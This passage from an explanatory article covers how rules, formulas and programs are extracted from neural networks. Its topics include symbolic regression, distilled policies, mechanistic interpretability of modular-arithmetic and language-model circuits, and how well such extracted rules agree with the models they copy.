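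There are a huge number of possible programs, so a person first writes a "sketch" that fixes the general form. This sketch allowed if-then-else choices between PID controllers, which are standard engineering devices that respond to the gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change. The algorithm tries programs similar to the current one, tunes their numbers, and picks the one whose actions are closest to the network's. Then, as in VIPER, the program drives a lap and the network supplies the right action for each situation that came up. The search stops when the program's reward no longer improves.

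It produced this rule for acceleration:

acceleration = 3.97 × gap + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (latest drop in engine speed)

The gap is the target engine speed minus the actual speed. The target is 0.44 (on the simulator's scale) when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The rule uses two of the 29 available sensors.

The programs were slower than the network, by 13% on an easier track and 45% on a harder one, but they finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues also proved that small changes in engine speed lead only to limited changes in acceleration.

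The sketch probably explains much of the performance on new tracks, since PID control encodes decades of engineering experience. Without a sketch, the search found no program that could complete a lap within twelve hours. It also failed when the program never drove during the search. Without the network as a teacher, the search found a program for the easier track that took twice as long per lap, and found none for the harder track.

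Later work has simplified the search. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a more direct method, which found short programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the network does.

### Formulas for the forces between particles

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data well. The user chooses the building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and exponentials, but doesn't have to specify the formula's structure.

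*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) fits formulas to parts of neural networks. The software records a part's inputs and outputs, then passes them to a search program called PySR. PySR keeps several populations of formulas. It repeatedly picks a few formulas at random, copies one of the better ones with a change, such as a different operator or a piece of another formula, and tunes the constants. For each length, it saves the most accurate formula found so far.

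In their main test, the researchers simulated four particles that attracted or repelled each other, then trained a network to predict each particle's acceleration. The network has two parts. The first takes one pair of particles at a time and outputs a "message" of a few numbers. The second converts the sum of the messages a particle receives into an acceleration. Forces on a particle also add up, so if each message has as many numbers as the force has components (two in two dimensions), an accurate network's messages must be the forces themselves or linear combinations of their components.

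The table shows part of PySR's output for one number in the messages, when the true force falls with the square of the distance. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles, r is the direct distance, and m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force. The table leaves out overall scale factors and added constants.

| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
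| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂ Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂ (Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂ (Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR chooses between them by calculating how much each extra unit of length reduces the error:

score = ln(previous error / new error) / (new length − previous length)

Going from length 16 to 18 halves the error, so the log of the error drops by ln(0.0260 / 0.0128) / 2 = 0.35 per unit of length. Going to length 20 gains almost nothing, so PySR picks the formula of length 18. This formula has the right form because Δx / r³ is the horizontal component of a force that falls as 1/r². The 0.59 reflects the network's mixture of the two components.

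Tan and colleagues tested several versions of the network on four force laws, with two message numbers for each law. When the messages were limited to two numbers, either from the start or by gradual pruning, PySR recovered the right form in all eight cases, though some formulas included a small extra constant or only one of the two directions. When the messages had 100 numbers, PySR succeeded in four of the eight cases.

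For electric charges, PySR failed on both main messages from the network with 100-number messages, even though that network predicted accelerations slightly better than the pruned one. Accuracy therefore does not explain the difference, and a network can predict well without any part that corresponds to the force.

PySR fails when applied to the raw data because it has to find two formulas at once, one for the force between a pair of particles and one for how a particle responds to the total force. If each formula has a million candidates, there are a trillion combinations. The trained network provides the intermediate values, so PySR can search for each formula separately and consider only two million candidates. The researchers also made the search easier by supplying Δx, Δy and r instead of raw positions.

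In another experiment, the team trained networks on just ten data points each from a cooling rod, a traveling wave and a damped spring. PySR recovered the exact solution in all three cases. But the training had penalized the networks for violating each system's known differential equation, so PySR found solutions to known laws rather than discovering the laws.

### Formulas that beat their teacher

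The Lorenz system is a simple model of convection, well known for being chaotic:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Tan and colleagues simulated one long path of a three-variable system in which tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to completely different paths. They turned the three variables into ten, each a random mixture of the originals. They then trained a network to compress the ten back to three, predict how those three change, and expand the result to ten again. The part that predicts the changes had about 4,600 parameters. They used PySR to replace it with three formulas containing only additions, subtractions and multiplications.

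On a later stretch of the same path, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2, compared with 15.7 for the formulas. Both errors are tiny relative to the variance of 8,631. But on 200 new paths with random starting points, the formulas had a substantially lower error than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a patchwork of approximations for the one path it was trained on. Short polynomials can't reproduce such a patchwork, so the search smoothed it out.

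The formulas approximate the dynamics well, and better than the network they came from, but they aren't an exact rewriting of the Lorenz equations. The network learned its own three coordinates, in which the Lorenz equations would look different. However, a linear change of coordinates can't create products of three variables, and two of the three formulas contain such products, with small coefficients.

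A network trained on many paths might have done at least as well as the formulas extracted from it. Still, the experiment shows that high fidelity isn't always desirable, because a perfect copy of the original network would have done just as badly on the new paths.

### A handover table for mobile phones

Distillation has also been tested outside simulators. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to decide when to switch a moving phone from one cell of a mobile network to another. They then distilled the neural network into a table and tested the table on a live indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones.

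They first condensed 19 raw measurements into five scores between 0 and 1: the signal quality of the current cell and of the target cell, how busy each one is, and how far the phone's service has deteriorated. Experts decided which measurements belong to which score, and small neural networks learned to calculate them. The team then fitted weighted rules to the teacher's preferences and kept the strongest. One resulting table is:

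1. If the target's signal score exceeds the current cell's by more than 0.12 and the target's load is below 0.47, switch.
2. Otherwise, if the current signal is below 0.32 and the target's is above 0.58, switch.
3. Otherwise, if deterioration is above 0.50, the target's signal is above 0.63 and its load is below 0.42, switch.
4. Otherwise, stay.

If the current cell scores 0.55 and a lightly loaded target scores 0.64, the phone normally stays because the difference is only 0.09, but it switches if its deterioration score rises above 0.50.

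The full distilled handover system earned 87% of the teacher's reward. It was also faster, taking at most 0.2 milliseconds for 99% of its decisions, compared with 3.1 milliseconds for the network. For a second task, dividing capacity between types of traffic, the team distilled the teacher into three formulas that kept 78% of its reward.

The table accounts for only part of that 87%. When another small network estimates that a decision is risky, a separate safety mechanism overrides the table and replays a past decision that worked in a similar situation. Without this mechanism, the reward falls to 81% of the teacher's, and the longest delays, which are otherwise shorter than the teacher's, become longer.

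Lu and colleagues also replaced the table with a neural network that used the same five scores. It earned 87% too, so the IF-THEN form accounted for almost none of the loss, which most likely came from condensing the measurements into five scores. In the capacity task, a network using the condensed scores earned 87% and the formulas earned 78%, so the short form did reduce performance there.

The scores also make the table less transparent, much as the external risk estimate does in Duke's credit model. An engineer can follow every comparison, but a score such as "signal quality 0.64" is the output of a small neural network. Rules that used the raw measurements avoided this problem but reached only 54%.

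### When distilling is cheaper than learning

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) compares the resources needed to distill a rule from a trained network with those needed to learn it directly from data. In the paper's definition, distillation succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting rule disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of cases. The person distilling has the whole model, including its weights, but doesn't know which inputs are common.

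If the chosen class of rules can always match the model as closely as one likes, the number of sample inputs needed is at most

n = ln(1/δ) / ε, rounded up

Reaching 99% fidelity with 95% confidence takes ln(20) / 0.01, or about 300, sampled inputs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the variety of possible rules, because the model already contains the answers and the samples are only needed to find which inputs matter. Learning the same rule from labelled data can take far more examples. The theorem doesn't limit how long the computation takes.

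Querying a trained network can also take less computation than learning the rule from examples. Suppose the network has learned a rule that depends on only five of 100 yes/no features. Finding those five from noisy random examples is widely believed to take on the order of 100⁵, or 10 billion, steps. Someone with access to the network can instead take two inputs that get different answers and, in one of them, change half of the features where they differ. The network's new answer shows which half contains a feature that matters. Repeating this about seven times isolates one such feature, so finding all five takes about 35 queries, plus some more to find the answers for the 32 combinations of the five.

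Decision trees are harder to extract. Finding a small tree that matches a network is NP-hard if one can only query the network, so no known method is fast in all cases. Boix-Adserà proves that this becomes feasible if one can also look at the activity inside the network, and if each partial path through the tree ("age over 30 and no missed payments") corresponds to a weighted sum of that activity. He tested extraction on networks that had learned random trees with 100 inputs. For trees of depth five, the extracted tree agreed with the true one on 97% to 100% of inputs, after checking about 0.02% of the possible paths.

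These networks had learned from data that a small tree had generated, so there was a small tree to find. Distillation can take far more samples when no rule in the class matches the model and the aim is only to find the best one available. Boix-Adserà constructs a case in which this takes at least m / (20,000 ε²) samples, where 2m is the number of possible inputs. With 30 yes/no features and ε = 0.01, that is about 270 million samples instead of a few hundred. This is a worst case, but it rules out a general guarantee that distillation needs few samples.

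### Rules too large to read

Extraction can also produce a tree that performs well but is too large for a person to understand. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 possible endpoints. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned 96% of the network's reward. A computer can still check such trees, and a person can trace a single decision, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) doesn't count deep trees as interpretable because people can't work through them on their own.

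The last gains in performance often require the largest increases in a rule's size. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, VIPER needed a tree of 31 nodes to draw level with its opponent, 127 to reach 20, and 769 to reach 21. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) reports a similar trade-off for programs that detect when a mouse is sniffing. A program of depth two was easy to read but inaccurate, while one of depth eight performed about as well as a neural network but was hard to interpret.

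Rules also become long when their form doesn't suit the problem. A decision tree needs 2²⁰ endpoints, more than a million, to decide whether an odd number of 20 switches are on, while a one-line program can do it by counting the switches that are on. In the capacity task, a decision tree using raw measurements had 532 nodes and performed much worse than the three formulas, which had 56 symbols in total.

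Tan and colleagues note that the search for a formula grows rapidly with the number of inputs, and that a network may spread one relationship over several parts, so that no single part yields a meaningful formula. They also used PySR to look for a formula for how Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, adds two three-digit numbers. PySR found x₀ + x₁, but it gave a better score to a longer formula containing a sine and two reciprocals. They take the extra terms as a sign of systematic errors in the model's arithmetic, though it is hard to say what a reader could learn from the sine.

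If no short formula fits the whole model, one can fit a formula to the model's behavior around a single case. On eight tabular datasets, such local formulas matched the model more closely than LIME, a popular method that fits a linear approximation around the case. But each formula holds only near its own case, so understanding the whole model may require many formulas.

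## Can the rule be read from a network's internal workings?

To establish a mechanism match, researchers have to look beyond a model's answers and examine its weights (its fitted parameters) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates for each input). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the algorithm in those numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes it as a cycle of splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess, for instance by changing an activation and seeing how the output responds. The test is essential because a network can contain information it never uses.

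### Addition on a circle

In the best-known success, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models. Their attention layers move information between positions in the input, and their MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position. This transformer had one layer of each kind, with 512 neurons in the MLP layer.

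There are 12,769 possible questions, and the team trained the network on 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on the rest. It started answering nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network does something closer to reading a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, with w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

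cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer always gets the highest score.

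One frequency could in principle identify the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. For 70 + 60 and k = 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1, while 25 scores 0.998, because moving 8 places turns the angle by 112/113 of a full circle. Every frequency has a near-tie like this, but with a different wrong answer, so the network adds the scores for five frequencies. The table shows some of the scores for 70 + 60, assuming all five count equally.

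| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 33 (and 1, which ties with it), so the right answer wins easily.

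### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing those activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%.

They also ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also found that the output layer depends almost entirely on ten combinations of the 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results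 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

This is much stronger evidence than matching answers alone. It also showed that the network built its trigonometric circuit between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while it was still failing on new questions, which could not be seen from its answers. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers.

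Other networks use similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

Multiplication modulo 113 at first looked much messier, because the networks seemed to use nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which the analysis arranged the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 51. Once the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and it shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. Someone who had tried only the usual ordering might have concluded that the network followed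 no simple rule.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Much of this research relies on what Sawant and Krejčí call the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If each network learned a different method, researchers would have to start again with every new network.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, seemed to have found a counterexample in addition modulo 59. They named the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. Networks whose attention layer was fixed instead of learned appeared to use another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. If two pairs of numbers have the same sum, their midpoints lie on the same line through the center, so the line identifies the answer. The score for candidate c is

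|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so the method can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of these networks and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 75%. The network was right 33% of the time with only one circle and 91% with three. It was running several imperfect copies of the method in parallel, each failing on different inputs.

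McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, later argued that these two algorithms are versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only the number 10 fits both. A prime modulus can't be split into factors like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer to the candidates near its peaks, and a few frequencies together leave only one.

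Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined networks that Zhong's team had trained and published. They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together and found that the inputs to these neurons formed the same disc in the Clock and Pizza networks. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock, as originally described, doesn't arise in practice.

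Researchers agree that these networks represent numbers as points on circles and pick the answer that several frequencies jointly indicate. They disagree mainly about the middle of the computation, where the network combines the two numbers. Whether there is one rule to extract therefore depends on how much detail the rule has to include. At any level of detail, the network doesn't use the rule most people would have expected, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

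### From recurrent networks to Python

Working out such an algorithm by hand takes a lot of effort. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the work for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers called the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that performs the task perfectly.
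2. Simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which leaves the network's answers the same. Then round any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Look for clusters in the hidden states and label them with bits or whole numbers. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Use symbolic regression to find short formulas for how these labels change and how they determine the output, and write the result as a Python program.

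In the network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, and MIPS labelled each with two bits. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. In the resulting program, the output is 1 if an odd number of the three incoming bits (two digits and the previous carry) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. This is ordinary column addition in base two. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the test set.

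The second step, simplification, can determine whether the result is readable. For a network trained to sum the last five numbers, MIPS produced hard-to-read equations with constants such as 198 and 483 when it skipped this step, but a program that stored the last five numbers and added them when it didn't.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so this measures how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that worked. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks when prompted to write a program from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better, because GPT-4 Turbo was given only a pair of ten-item lists and three attempts per task.

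MIPS's failures include tasks with very short programs, such as finding the largest number so far. Michaud and colleagues identified two main causes. Sometimes noise in the hidden states made a few entries in the extracted table wrong, so no simple formula fitted the table, even though a person could see the pattern. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities that MIPS can't represent as bits or whole numbers. A failed extraction is therefore only weak evidence that a network contains no simple rule.

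### Translating transformers into programs

MIPS works on recurrent networks, but current language models are transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The first translation is exact if the step that rescales the network's activations behaves like a linear function. It can be very large, because it has a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers. The software then removes any part that barely affects the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations.

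The translation of a four-layer transformer that finds the most common character in a string had 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. Pruning also reduced the translation of a one-layer transformer for the same task from 56 lines to three. The program calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores and picks the character with the highest score.

Another program copies a string in which no character repeats. It first labels each character with the one before it. To continue a copy of "cat" after the "c", it looks for the character labelled "c" and finds "a". Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in large language models.

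Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program and the transformer make the same predictions on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended on whether the transformer, trained on strings of up to 50 characters, generalized to strings of up to 150. On algorithmic tasks such as copying and sorting, they could translate the transformers that generalized but not those that didn't. On tasks that involved recognizing valid strings, such as correctly nested brackets, they could translate 9 of the 14 that generalized and none of the 3 that didn't.

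Huang and colleagues read this as evidence that transformers often contain short programs when they generalize to longer inputs, and probably rely on messier shortcuts when they don't. The first claim is well supported because the programs come from the transformers' own weights, although a 90% match leaves room for exceptions. The second is less certain because the method also failed on five transformers that did generalize, and the team acknowledges that it can miss a short program.

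### Transformers trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the training, forcing most of the weights to be zero in transformers trained on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow. The team then searched each model for the smallest part, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

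In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention layer carries that information to the end of the text.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold, rather than counting the open brackets as one would expect. The two methods agree on short lists, but the average shrinks as a list gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 symbols, but only 0.02 among 100.

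From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. They also made it close too many by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list. Long nested lists also caused ordinary transformers of similar ability to close too few. Someone who had tested the model only on short lists and assumed it was counting would have missed errors like these.

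The team interpreted three of the simplest circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable systems. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task.

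*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary transformers.

### How language models do arithmetic

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and nothing forces them to learn a single method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. To find which parts mattered, they replaced activations with those from a different question and measured how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough for the model to answer correctly.

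Most of these neurons followed simple patterns. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Suppose a second raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third does the same for answers between 140 and 160. Each neuron also raises the scores of many wrong answers, but only 158 gets a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic, although they counted any overlap above 60% as a match.

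*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports more structure in three models, two of which Nikankin's team had also studied. For sums of two numbers below 100, the models represent each number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 37 + 45, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 2, while the line and the circle with period 100 show that the answer is around 82. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, attention layers bring the two numbers together, and later layers represent their sum in the same way and use that representation to produce the answer.

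Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this representation by giving it a question with the wrong first number and replacing the activations for that number with values calculated from the line and circles for the correct number. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 points. Inserting the real activations raised it by 8.3, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. The line and circles worked less well on some other tasks, such as whole-number division, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

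The two accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 8 is a heuristic in the first account, but it can also be described as responding to one section of the circle with period 10. The circles and the line also work in parallel, with some providing the last digit and others the rough size. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like patterns play a role but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

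Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models use the Clock algorithm. They give evidence that a representation of the sum appears in the models, but the Pizza method also ends with the angle of the sum, so this evidence doesn't settle how the models calculate it.

Neither account describes exact addition. GPT-J answered 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's questions correctly, and Llama3.1-8B answered 98%. The rule "add the two numbers" matches the model's answer only when the model is right, so its fidelity to GPT-J is also 80.5%. A rule with higher fidelity would have to reproduce GPT-J's errors, which probably depend on how closely many partial signals agree for each question.

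The formulas that Tan and colleagues fitted to the smaller Llama-3.2-1B with SymTorch give examples of such errors. For multiplying two three-digit numbers, the top-ranked formula was the correct product plus a small term containing a sine, which adds about 10 to the correct answer of 60,000 for 200 × 300. The correct formula was among the candidates but didn't rank first, as was also the case for addition and for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

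These formulas describe what the model answers, not how it calculates, and some may reflect the search more than the model. The top-ranked formula for temperature, as printed, converts 20 °C to about 33 °F instead of 68 °F, even though Tan and colleagues think the model gets this task mostly right. The search never found the correct formula for counting the 1s in a string of six digits. Tan and colleagues suggest that this may reflect known theoretical limits on counting in transformers, but those limits apply when strings can be arbitrarily long and wouldn't prevent a transformer from counting to six.

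## How can one check that the rule and the model agree?

Huang and colleagues required 90% agreement from their translated programs. Anyone who can query a model can test for such agreement without access to its weights, but the test covers only the inputs tried.

### What 10,000 agreements show

Suppose the rule and the model disagree on a share ε of all cases. The probability that n random cases contain no disagreement is

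(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

If a rule and a model disagreed on 3 cases in 10,000, the chance of finding no disagreement in 10,000 random cases would be about e^(−3), or 5%. So if they agree on all 10,000, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. For n random cases with no disagreement, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bank that makes a million decisions a year could still see about 300 of them change if it replaced the model with the rule. To bring the limit down to one in a million, it would have to test about 3 million cases without finding a disagreement.

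The calculation assumes that the tester chose the rule before looking at the test cases. If the tester instead tries 1,000 rules on the same 10,000 cases and keeps one that never disagrees with the model, the limit rises to ln(1,000 / 0.05) / 10,000, or about 10 in 10,000.

The limit also applies only to the average disagreement rate across all applicants. If one applicant in 1,000 is over 85, the test includes about ten such people, and ten agreements out of ten are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 26% in that age group. The test gives no limit for inputs unlike any in the sample. A test on last year's applicants is weak evidence about next year's if a recession changes who applies.

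### Rudin's objection to imperfect copies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using a simple copy of a model to explain it. A perfect copy would make the original model unnecessary. A copy that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the model itself.

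Anyone who can run both the rule and the model can see where their predictions differ, and can withhold the rule's explanation in those cases. But Rudin points out that the rule and the model can make the same prediction for different reasons. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both factors are correlated with race in the available data, a rule that uses race could reproduce many of a model's predictions. It would then be false to tell a defendant that the model predicted an arrest because of race, even though the predictions matched.

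Both problems matter less if the rule replaces the model. When a court decides by the rule, the rule's reasons are the real reasons, whatever the old model computed. Any disagreement between the two is then a change of policy, and one should compare how often each is right. Fidelity still matters if people want to use evidence about the model, such as years of safe operation, to support the rule, because that evidence applies only as far as the two agree.

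*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyzes how copying a model relates to being right. The underlying algebra is simple. If t is the true value, m the model's prediction and r the rule's, then

average of (t − r)² = average of (t − m)² + average of (m − r)² + 2 × average of (t − m)(m − r)

The three terms on the right are the model's error, the disagreement between the model and the rule, and a correction that is negative when the rule tends to differ from the model in the direction of the truth. A rule that copies the model perfectly has the same error as the model. If the model's error is 4 and the disagreement is 1, the rule's error can be anywhere from 1 to 9.

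### Students that fail to match their teachers

Researchers have studied fidelity most thoroughly in neural networks that learn to imitate other neural networks. When the two networks have the same structure, a perfect copy is possible, but Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that training often fails to produce one.

In an easy case, a student network trained to copy a teacher network matched it closely. The teacher was a small network that had learned to read handwritten digits from only 200 examples. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's answers to several hundred thousand images, gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger network and a student with the same architecture agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. When the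 teacher was a combination of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement.

These figures need a baseline, because accurate models often agree without either copying the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also compared each teacher with students of a different, independently trained teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

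The mismatch came mainly from the training procedure. Starting from random weights, one student matched its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the starting weights were mixed from the teacher's weights (37.5%) and random numbers (62.5%), so training could find the solution when it started close enough.

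An explicit rule usually can't match a network perfectly, but some methods for fitting rules can prove that a rule is the best of its kind. CORELS can do this for rule lists on its training data, and it could do the same with a model's outputs as the labels.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that fidelity is hard to achieve. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained 4,189 networks on images, audio and text. They compared students with networks that had no teacher, and with networks whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability. Distillation often made students only marginally more similar to the teacher than these controls were. Where distillation had a clear effect, it increased agreement on the teacher's wrong answers more than on its right ones. This is probably partly because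 any well-trained network already shares most of the teacher's right answers, which leaves little room for agreement on them to increase.

The uninformative teacher often improved accuracy more than the real one. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* that the real teacher matters much more when the student has little data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61%, while softening the labels evenly added less than half a point. Fidelity rose with these gains but never reached 100%.

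With language models, too, a good score doesn't show that a student has copied its teacher closely. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that distillation improved the average scores of small models by up to 10%. But on mathematics problems, a student's score had no significant correlation with how often it agreed with its teacher. High-scoring students didn't always reproduce the teacher's reasoning either, although the study measured this by overlap in wording, which misses cases where a student makes the same argument in different words. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what a student has lost as well as how much of the teacher's score it has kept.

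### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Near-perfect agreement on one task can also be misleading. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1% of the spread in positions.

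Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance. The simulated orbits obey this law, so anyone who compared the transformer's predictions with Newton's would have found almost perfect fidelity.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer, training it further on a small amount of new data, to output the force on a planet instead of its position. If it already relied on Newton's law, it should have needed few examples. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the transformer predicted the force at the other points badly.

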